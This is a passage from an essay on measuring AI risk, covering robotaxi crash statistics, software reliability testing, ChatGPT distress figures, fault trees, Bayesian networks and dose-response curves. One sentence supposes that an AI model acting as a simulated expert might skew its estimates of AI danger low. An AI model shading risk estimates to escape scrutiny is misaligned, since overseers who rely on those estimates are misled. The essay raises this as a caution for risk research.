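Driverless cars are the best case for trying these methods on AI, because police and insurers have counted crashes for decades and miles are a natural unit of exposure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

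A fleet whose cars sometimes kill people would have to drive much further. If its death rate were close to that of human drivers, measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. If the fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, it would have to drive 11 billion miles, or for about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent tests for injuries take 3.9 million miles with no injuries, 125 million to measure the rate, and 161 million to show a 20% improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before they put the cars on sale.

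Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since collected much of this evidence by carrying paying passengers. It runs about 4,000 cars and has driven 50 million more miles since its previous safety report, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). At 50 million miles a quarter, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months, but driving 11 billion still takes 55 years.

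By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places, a reduction of 82%. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. With this many crashes, chance has little effect on the estimate. If the human figure is exact, the true reduction is probably between 79% and 85%. The reduction is 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, which make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

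The larger uncertainty is in the figure for human drivers. Waymo takes it from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The reduction would still be about 74% without that adjustment, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

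Some critics object that the average human is too easy a comparison, because that average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that the average is what its cars replace, and cites insurance data covering 25 million miles. Its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That comparison addresses the objection about old cars, but not the one about drunk drivers. A sober, careful person deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want to compare it with sober, careful drivers, but nobody records how many miles those drivers travel.

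An outside study broadly supports the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that injury crashes were 81% lower, but that the cars' crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'. The institute's president also warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

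Deaths are much harder to judge. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles would lead to about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Crash statistics of this kind count such a death regardless of fault. One death raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the distance needed to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor match because it includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles. Waymo has published a human benchmark for fatal crashes but says it hasn't yet driven far enough to use it.

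For now, the best evidence on deaths comes from counting all crashes that involve serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%. Cars that avoid nearly all serious injuries are unlikely to kill people as often as human drivers do, though they could if a rare fault killed people without first causing a series of injuries.

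### Failures that arrive together

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and cars that run the same software aren't independent. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closure, but several cars made the same mistake in the same place. This matters statistically because a software fault can affect every car that meets the same conditions, whereas usually only a few human drivers misread a closure. The 271 million miles in the safety analysis were all on surface streets, so they could not have revealed how the cars handle a closed freeway. Phil Koopman, a car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly complains in Infobae that combined safety figures can work as publicity that plays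 down unusual cases.

Chatbot tests have the same weakness. Suppose a tester asks 30 dosing questions in 100 wordings each and finds no errors. If the 3,000 answers were independent trials, this would put the error rate below one in a thousand. But if the model gets a given question right or wrong however the tester words it, there were only 30 independent trials, and the bound is one in ten.

### What testing can't establish

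Software engineers faced these limits long before driverless cars. Aviation authorities wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight-control program to a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

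Engineers can try to do better by fixing each bug they find, plotting how the failure rate falls, and extending the line. Butler and Finelli did this with data from a real program. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The method fails because the common bugs show up first, leaving rare ones that take much longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a study of large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

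Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a reasonable person should believe after a long run without failures. If that person starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the software will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has, on that evidence alone, an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, so an even chance of a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and concludes that the software will probably run for a million must have been nearly that confident before the test. That confidence can be reasonable if it comes from a simple design or a long history of similar products, but then the design or the history is the main evidence.

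Redundancy solves the problem less well than engineers sometimes hope, because in experiments separately written programs have tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. The same concern applies when developers use one AI model to check another. If each model fails once in a thousand cases, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million cases. But if the checker misses one in ten of the first model's errors, the pair will let through one error in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as many.

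Few people need a chatbot to be as reliable as an aircraft, and many useful claims about AI are modest enough to test. When a claim is too strong to test, Littlewood and Strigini suggest reducing how much depends on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, so plants also needed separate protection. The remaining option is to model the steps that lead to the harm and estimate its probability from them, without observing the harm itself.

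### A new version is a new product

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but AI developers constantly change their systems. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad it could be. Engineers have to run the fixed program for a long time again to be confident that it is at least as reliable as the old one.

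Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because each release alone has too little data. This is a sensible way to measure the service's record so far, but it is weaker evidence about the current software. If Waymo replaced its software every quarter (a hypothetical interval), each version would drive about 50 million miles. Even if a version had no deaths, we could conclude only that its death rate was below six per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate. Waymo relies on a separate safety case to approve each release.

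Old evidence still counts for something. Say that a chatbot has a well-established injury rate of one in a million uses, and that its developer puts the chance that an update has raised the rate to one in a thousand at 1%. The probability of injury on the next use is then

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 11/1,000,000

The update has made the risk eleven times as high, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the update introduced a serious fault. Such a fault would show up quickly, so after 3,000 harmless uses the probability of harm falls to about 1.5 in a million. But a fault that appears only in unusual conditions could go undetected through millions of ordinary uses.

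How much of the evidence from an old version applies to a new one depends on how similar they are, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software. Similarity is even harder to judge for large language models, because a developer often trains the new model afresh instead of changing a few parts of the old one. The developer's record of safe releases provides only limited reassurance. If a company has released n safe models, and the assessor began with no opinion about its methods, the chance that the next is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh model is unsafe.

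Better statistics have not solved the problem. Later research tries to account for changes to a car or its use, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a safety engineers' mailing list by someone who co-wrote a follow-up to Kalra and Paddock's work. Strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence in a car after it has driven safely still depends heavily on confidence in it beforehand.

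### Counting people in distress

For some harms the trouble is the reverse: there are plenty of cases, but nobody knows how many of them the product caused. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many of ChatGPT's users show signs of mental distress in a given week. The company had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so the shares convert into people as follows:

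| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so their figures can't be added together. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, because the same person may appear in more than one week.

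OpenAI warns that such rare signs are hard to measure and that its detection system flags some people wrongly. If the system wrongly flagged even one unaffected user in 2,000, and OpenAI didn't correct for it, false alarms would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row. The system will also miss people who are ill but don't show it in their chats.

Even perfect figures would measure prevalence, the share of people who have a condition, whatever the cause. Many of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning would have been suicidal if ChatGPT had never existed, and some may have opened it because they were. The harm that the product causes is the attributable risk:

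attributable risk = risk among users − risk among the same kind of people without the product

OpenAI's figures don't include the second term, and it can't be derived by combining them with the company's test results. OpenAI's new model failed to give the desired response in 9% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Multiplying 1.2 million by 9% would not give the number of people harmed. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, and an undesired reply does not necessarily harm the user.

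The usual remedy is a control group. Researchers in the methoxyflurane study expected about 16 cases of liver trouble even if the drug caused none, so they included similar patients who didn't receive it. A study of ChatGPT would likewise need users and non-users who were alike in age, health and circumstances before the users started. It would have to measure something outside the chats, such as hospital admissions for a first episode of psychosis, because non-users have no chats to search. People already in distress may also use chatbots more. Randomised trials, which assign people to use a chatbot or not, deal best with that problem, but they are usually far too small to detect rare harms.

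Detecting a small increase in a rare harm can require studying millions of people. Suppose that 140 in 100,000 non-users have a first episode of psychosis in a year, and that using the product raises this to 150. Among 800 million users, that would mean 80,000 more people a year. Yet a study of 100,000 users and 100,000 non-users would probably miss the increase, because chance alone often produces a difference that large. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 2.3 million people in each group.

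## How is the probability estimated when the harm has not happened yet?

No known epidemic has started with an AI model's help, so nobody can estimate the probability of one by counting past cases. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when reactors had not run long enough to show how often serious accidents happen. They broke an accident into steps, estimated the probability of each step from the available evidence, and combined the results. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, works because the steps can be common even when the accident is rare. For example, a pump may fail every few years in a plant that has never come close to a meltdown.

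### Fault trees and event trees

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known by its report number, WASH-1400, was the first large-scale use of two kinds of diagram to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), by Jackson, Raman and colleagues. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward at each safeguard, which either works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backward to its causes. Sometimes all the causes must occur together (AND), and sometimes any one of them is enough (OR). If two causes A and B are independent,

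P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

Chatbot B, the medicines chatbot whose faulty update could kill 10,000 people, can serve as an example. Suppose its developer writes an update with such a fault once every five years, a probability of 0.2 a year. Automatic checks examine each update before release, and then a team of pharmacists does. The event tree has three branches:

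| What happens to the faulty update | Calculation | Chance per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automatic checks stop it | 0.2 × 0.95 | 0.19 | 0 |
| The checks miss it and the pharmacists stop it | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.891 | 0.0089 | 0 |
| Both miss it | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.109 | 0.0011 | 10,000 |

The failure probabilities in the table come from two small fault trees. The automatic checks miss the fault only if the affected drug is absent from the list of test questions (0.1) AND a second AI model reviewing the update overlooks the error (0.5), which gives 0.05. The pharmacists miss it if the drug is absent from their own list (0.1) OR they misread the answer (0.01), which gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.109. The developer can therefore calculate the chance of a disaster, about one in 900 a year, before one has happened.

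Suppose the pharmacists save time by using the same list as the automatic checks. Whenever the automatic checks miss the fault, the drug is absent from the list, so the pharmacists miss it too. The chance of a disaster rises to 0.2 × 0.05, or one in 100 a year, although no probability in either fault tree has changed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### The Lewis review

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the rule of three, engineers would have needed 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown to support that figure from operating records alone. A group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and reported in 1978.

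Lewis's group endorsed the method and wanted the commission to use it more widely, but it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. It also found the stated uncertainties "greatly understated". The study had little data on many components and no satisfactory way to quantify common-cause failures or the behaviour of operators during an accident. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

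Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. One accident provided little evidence about whether one in 20,000 was the right total, but the study had correctly identified the kinds of failure to look for.

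### Bands instead of points

Engineers can measure the failure rates of a reactor's parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that an AI model can't be divided into parts like these. Its developers did not design its decision rules and can't read them, and it may fail in ways that the risk analysis did not include. The paper compares assessing an AI model to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

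Their answer is to estimate probability and severity in broad bands, each of which may span a factor of ten. Assessors can split the probability into three parts:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Suppose an assessor is sure that a capability exists, puts the chance of misuse this year between one in 100 and one in ten, and puts the chance that misuse leads to harm between one in 1,000 and one in 100. The chance of harm is then between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The two estimates each span a factor of ten, so their product spans a factor of 100. This range reflects how little the assessor knows, but it is too wide to show whether the risk is below a limit of, say, one in 10,000.

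Wisakanto and colleagues are more concerned with finding all the important hazards than with measuring any one of them precisely. An assessor goes through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor imagines each item at its highest plausible level, holds everything else fixed, and looks for harms that become possible. These include harms from competence, such as skilled manipulation of people, as well as harms from error, such as a wrong dose.

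The assessor then traces each path forward from the system to the harm, as in an event tree, and backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. The assessor also records the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Examining so many paths leaves less time for each one. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

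### Six steps from a scenario to a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, make the opposite choice and study a few scenarios in detail. For deliberate misuse, they calculate

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

The first step is to choose the scenarios. Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and attack, which produces 560 combinations for cybercrime, and keep those that are realistic, historically common, or likely to change with AI. The second step is to break each attack into stages that an expert can estimate. Smaller stages are easier to estimate, but estimating them all takes more work, and the breakdown can miss routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate.

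The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, mostly from incident reports and past cases. Murray and colleagues then ask an expert to review the figures. To find out whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three. It was a good test, though with only one reviewer.

The fourth step is to choose a benchmark relevant to each part of the calculation, and the fifth is to ask experts what a score would mean in practice. Given the hardest benchmark task that an AI model can reliably solve, the experts estimate how likely an attacker with access to that model is to get through this stage. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Their answers form a curve that converts a benchmark score into a probability, so researchers can estimate the risk from a new AI model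 without starting again.

In this kind of structured expert elicitation, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then revise their answers. Researchers combine only the revised answers. The discussion can reveal that two experts disagreed only because they had imagined different attacks.

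The sixth step, Monte Carlo simulation, combines the ranges. A computer draws one value at random from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how widely the total could vary.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for a general kind of attack on companies. Before AI, attackers make 200 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $10 million. With AI, they make 300 attempts a year, 8% succeed, and each success does $1.25 million of damage, for a total of $30 million. The harm triples even though no single factor rises by more than 60%.

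Now suppose the experts give a range for each factor and are 90% confident in each range. Assume that the factors are independent and that each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given ratio as too low by the same ratio.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 (100 to 400) | 300 (100 to 900) |
| Chance of success | 5% (2.5% to 10%) | 8% (2.7% to 24%) |
| Damage per success | $1 million ($0.5 to $2 million) | $1.25 million ($0.4 to $3.75 million) |
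| Annual damage, central estimate | $10 million | $30 million |
| Annual damage, 90% range | $3 to $33 million | $4.5 to $200 million |
| Annual damage, average | $13 million | $59 million |

The averages are higher than the central estimates because damage can exceed $30 million by far more than it can fall short of it. Expected harm is the average, so it rises more than fourfold, from $13 million to $59 million, rather than threefold as the central estimates suggested. An assessor who uses only best guesses misses the part of that increase that comes from the experts' greater uncertainty about AI.

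### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the six steps to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It compared the risk without AI to the risk with the best AI of October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task on the paper's two hacking benchmarks.

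The AI of 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. An AI that could solve every task would increase expected damage further. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging. Attackers' skill didn't predict how much AI would help them.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. This is partly an artefact of who supplied the estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. Each scenario the experts worked on required 50 estimates from each of them, and they had time for only one, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts.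 These simulated experts sometimes argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the average for the same reason that wide ranges raised it in the worked example.

Both human and simulated experts estimated one scenario, which gives some idea of how far to trust the simulated experts. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large. The human experts' estimates also had flaws. One expert estimated that AI would cut a factor to a third of its baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer however difficult the benchmark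 task was.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their calculations assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The figures for 2025 are already out of date, because OpenAI's Astra crossed the company's Critical threshold for cyber abilities less than a year later.

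### Bayesian networks

The steps of an attack often have a common cause, just as Chatbot B's two checks shared a list. A Bayesian network represents such causes in a diagram. Each node is something uncertain, such as an attacker's skill, and each arrow shows that one node affects the probabilities of another.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker's AI model is equally likely to be strong or weak. With a strong model each step succeeds 80% of the time, and with a weak one 20%. On average each step succeeds half the time, so an assessor who treats the steps as independent will put the chance of completing all five at 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A network in which all five steps depend on the model's strength gives a different answer:

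0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 16%

The network also shows how new evidence changes the estimate. If investigators discover that the attacker has completed the first step, the probability that the model is strong rises from 50% to 80%. The chance that the attacker will complete the other four steps then rises from 21% to 33%.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to set risk thresholds, with phishing as the example. The last node in a network could have states ranging from "low" to "intolerable". A regulator could require an audit or a pause when the probability of "intolerable" passed a set level. The network would combine benchmark results, incident reports and expert opinion, and its users would update it as new evidence arrived.

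An assessor can treat an expert's opinion as equivalent to a number of observations. If the expert puts an attack's chance of success at 20%, and the assessor gives this opinion the weight of ten cases, it counts as two successes in ten. If attackers then succeed in five of ten real cases, the combined estimate is seven in 20, or 35%.

Jackson and colleagues favour networks over fault trees, which they consider too static, and over Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs historical data. But Murray and colleagues ran their simulation on expert estimates and arranged their attack steps in a simple Bayesian network with fault trees inside it, so the two approaches differ less in method than in purpose. Murray and colleagues estimate damage in dollars, while Jackson and colleagues want to know when a risk becomes intolerable, and acknowledge that society rather than statistics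 has to define "intolerable".

Networks also have practical limits. If a node depends on ten yes-or-no causes, someone may have to supply a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard network can't contain loops, so it is poorly suited to representing a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

### Where the estimates are weakest

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) lists weaknesses in the field, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray and Wisakanto both contributed to it.

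The first weakness is that benchmarks measure ability, not the probability of harm. In Murray and colleagues' method, experts connect the two by judgement alone, because there are no data relating benchmark scores to successful attacks. Some of these connections are weak. The researchers had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so they estimated that part of an attack from scores on hacking tasks.

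Jackson and colleagues also criticise most current risk models for assuming that their parameters are independent. An AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the others, and easier attacks probably attract more attackers. The number of pairs that might be correlated grows faster than the number of parameters:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

The number of pairs rises from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts to estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did, but they don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers.

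In the worked example, the 90% range with AI was $4.5 million to $200 million. That calculation treated the three factors as independent, so a high value for one was often offset by a low value for another. If all three rise and fall together, the range becomes $1.1 million to $810 million and the average rises from $59 million to about $220 million, even though the experts' ranges for each factor are unchanged. Assuming independence when the factors are linked makes the uncertainty look too small, which is the mistake Lewis's group worried about in the reactor study.

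Assessors can't simply estimate all 45 correlations, because each would be another uncertain number with little evidence behind it, and adding such numbers eventually makes the result worse. Several workshop participants doubted that the available data justified complicated models, which is a reasonable argument for using fewer parameters.

Incident records could replace some of the guesswork, but they are biased. Companies tend to publicise successes rather than failures, and sources disagree widely about how much damage an attack did. Databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped anyone exploit them. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also find it harder to establish a baseline of what attackers achieve without it.

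Nobody has settled how to validate these models. An insurer can check a flood model against records of floods, but these catastrophes have not occurred, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can check parts of a risk model, for example by giving randomly chosen novices access to an AI model, measuring how much it improves their performance on a task, and comparing the result with the experts' estimate. In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues suggest giving a network only the evidence available before a known attack and seeing whether it predicts the attack. This would be useful, but people who build a network after an attack may shape it, even unintentionally, to fit what they know happened.

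Simulated experts add another problem because an AI model is then estimating the danger from AI. If the model could infer how the estimates would be used, it might have an incentive to make them low.

### What an uncertain model is good for

These methods can be useful even if their totals are inaccurate, because building the model forces people to write down their assumptions, which lets others find mistakes. The developer of Chatbot B could discover from a fault tree that its two checks use the same list, and fix this cheaply without knowing whether the chance of disaster was one in 100 or one in 1,000. When two experts disagree about the total, the model can show that they agree about everything except, say, the number of attackers. A numerical prediction is also much easier to test than a prediction of a "significant" increase. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold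 and damage stays flat, something in the model is probably wrong.

Models are also useful for comparing safeguards when the total damage is uncertain. In the worked example, suppose one safeguard would halve the attackers' chance of success and another would cut their attempts by a fifth. The first prevents more damage whether the annual total is $4.5 million or $200 million. For this reason, the workshop paper recommends building several models with different assumptions. If their damage estimates differ but they all produce the same ranking of safeguards, a decision-maker can have some confidence in it.

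A ranking doesn't settle how much to spend. The better safeguard might cost $10 million a year and prevent about $2 million of damage at the low end of the range but $100 million at the high end. A ranking also doesn't show that a risk is below a limit. No list of scenarios is complete, so the estimated total risk may well be too low, which means it can't be used to show that a system is safe enough, though it can still be used to identify a serious danger.

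In all five industries that Touzet and colleagues examined, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, organisations combine probability estimates with deterministic guarantees, which are firm requirements that rule out the worst outcomes whatever their estimated probability. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI, but developers currently can't offer strong guarantees of this kind because they don't understand their models' internal workings well enough to prove what a model will never do.

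## Does harm from AI depend on the dose?

Dose-response assessment, the second of the Red Book's four steps, measures how harm changes with exposure. A painkiller that stops a headache at two tablets can destroy the liver at thirty, so knowing only that the tablets can be dangerous isn't very useful. Early results from randomised trials don't fit well with the common assumption that AI works the same way, and that a few minutes a day with a chatbot are harmless while several hours are not.

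### From dose to risk in toxicology

The dose is the amount a person or animal takes in, usually in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The response is either the share of a group that shows an effect, such as tumours, or the size of a change, such as an increase in liver weight. Suppose toxicologists feed a chemical to four groups of 50 rats, with these invented results:

| Daily dose (mg per kg) | Rats with liver damage |
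|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 50 |
| 5 | 1 of 50 |
| 20 | 3 of 50 |
| 80 | 15 of 50 |

The traditional method is to find the highest tested dose that caused no noticeable harm, called the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). Here it is 20 mg, because the difference between three damaged livers and one could easily be chance. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Risk Assessment for Other Effects* explains that assessors focus on the first harmful effect to appear as the dose rises in the most sensitive species. They need professional judgement to decide which effects count as harmful.

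A dose may have an effect even if none is observed in a study. If none of ten rats falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 26%. Smaller studies miss more effects and tend to produce higher NOAELs, so a manufacturer can get a laxer limit by testing fewer rats.

The benchmark dose largely avoids this problem. Toxicologists fit a curve to all the results, estimate the dose at which, for example, an extra 10% of the animals would respond, and use the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval. For these rats, the benchmark dose might be about 30 mg and its lower limit about 20 mg. A smaller study would have a wider interval and so a stricter limit. The Committee on Toxicity, which advises the British government, nonetheless recommends using the method alongside the NOAEL rather than in place of it, in *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework*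 (2026). Different programs can calculate different benchmark doses from the same data, and the committee worries that assessors will pick the experiments that suit the software.

Toxicologists then divide by uncertainty factors, commonly ten because people may be more sensitive than rats and another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. Dividing 20 mg by 100 gives a reference dose of 0.2 mg per kg per day, or 12 mg a day for an adult who weighs 60 kg. If that adult takes in 24 mg a day, their "hazard quotient" is 2, meaning twice the reference dose. The EPA warns that the quotient is not a probability. So for most harms other than cancer, toxicologists identify a dose that is probably harmless. They don't calculate a risk, and they say little about how many people a larger dose would hurt.

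For many carcinogens they do estimate a probability, by drawing a straight line from the benchmark dose down to zero. If the lower limit for a 10% increase in tumours is 20 mg per kg a day, each milligram per kg adds 0.1/20, or 0.5%, to the lifetime risk. A daily intake of 0.002 mg per kg therefore adds a risk of one in 100,000, which a regulator can compare with a target such as one in a million. But this intake is 2,500 times less than the lowest dose any rat received, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the line is straight.

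### One data point, five curves

Suppose researchers discover that 1% of people who use a companion chatbot for four hours a day have a serious depressive episode because of it. Another 100 million people use it for 15 minutes a day, and nobody has studied them. A linear model divides the risk by 16, because 15 minutes is a sixteenth of four hours:

1% × 0.25/4 = 0.0625%

That is 62,500 people. Other curves also pass through the one known point:

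| Assumed curve | Share of light users harmed | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no threshold | 0.0625% | 62,500 |
| Threshold at one hour a day | 0 | 0 |
| Risk rises with the square of the dose | 0.0039% | 3,900 |
| Risk rises with the square root of the dose | 0.25% | 250,000 |
| Non-monotonic: light use protects one person in 10,000 | −0.01% | 10,000 fewer than without the chatbot |

A non-monotonic curve changes direction, as with vitamins, where both too little and too much cause illness. In the first four curves, by contrast, more use is never safer.

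More data would be of limited help, because detecting an effect one-sixteenth as large takes roughly 256 times as many people. If 5% of people would have such an episode anyway, researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group to detect the increase among heavy users, and about 1.9 million in each group to detect it among light users.

Meanwhile, the developer has to decide what to do. Say the chatbot also has a million users who spend four hours a day on it, and 10,000 of them come to harm. Under the linear model, the total is 72,500 cases, mostly among light users, and a two-hour daily cap would prevent only 5,000 of them. If the risk instead starts at one hour and rises in a straight line from there, all 10,000 cases are among the heavy users, and the same cap would prevent two thirds of them.

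Sometimes the way a harm comes about determines the shape of the dose-response curve. The linear model is right for the medicines chatbot because each question carries a separate one-in-two-million chance of injury. Ten questions carry ten times that chance, and no number of questions is completely safe. Lost sleep doesn't follow this model, because someone who puts the phone away at ten every evening probably loses none, however long they chatted in the afternoon. For depression and dependence, nobody knows the mechanism well enough to choose a curve.

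### The fight over low doses of radiation

Radiation protection specialists have disagreed for decades about which of these curves to use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Tissue damage, such as a skin burn, appears only above a threshold dose, so a limit set below the threshold prevents it. Cancer is partly a matter of chance. A higher dose makes it more likely but no more severe, and the linear no-threshold model assumes that the added probability is proportional to the dose, down to zero.

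Much of the evidence on radiation and cancer comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Their added cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligray, roughly twice what American rules allow a worker to receive in a year. At lower doses, ordinary variation in cancer deaths hides any effect, since about a fifth of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. It is a reasonable guess that risk stays proportional all the way down to zero, because cells don't always repair the damage from even a single track of radiation. A 2020 review of low-dose studies, which the NRC cites, concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, one-fifth of the annual limit for workers.

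If no dose is harmless, a dose under the legal limit still carries some risk. For about 50 years American rules have also required nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle called ALARA. In 2015 petitioners asked the NRC to abandon both ALARA and the linear model. They argued that low doses of radiation are good for people, a theory called hormesis. They wanted to double the limit for workers and raise the limit for the public, which is now one-fiftieth of the workers' limit, to the same level. The NRC refused in 2021 because no major scientific advisory body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

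In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, one of several orders meant to increase the supply of nuclear power, partly for AI data centres. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* notes that the order cited no evidence for its claim that the linear model and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis". The essay also says the order instructed the NRC to adopt fixed limits, but the wording the NRC quotes only required it to consider them.

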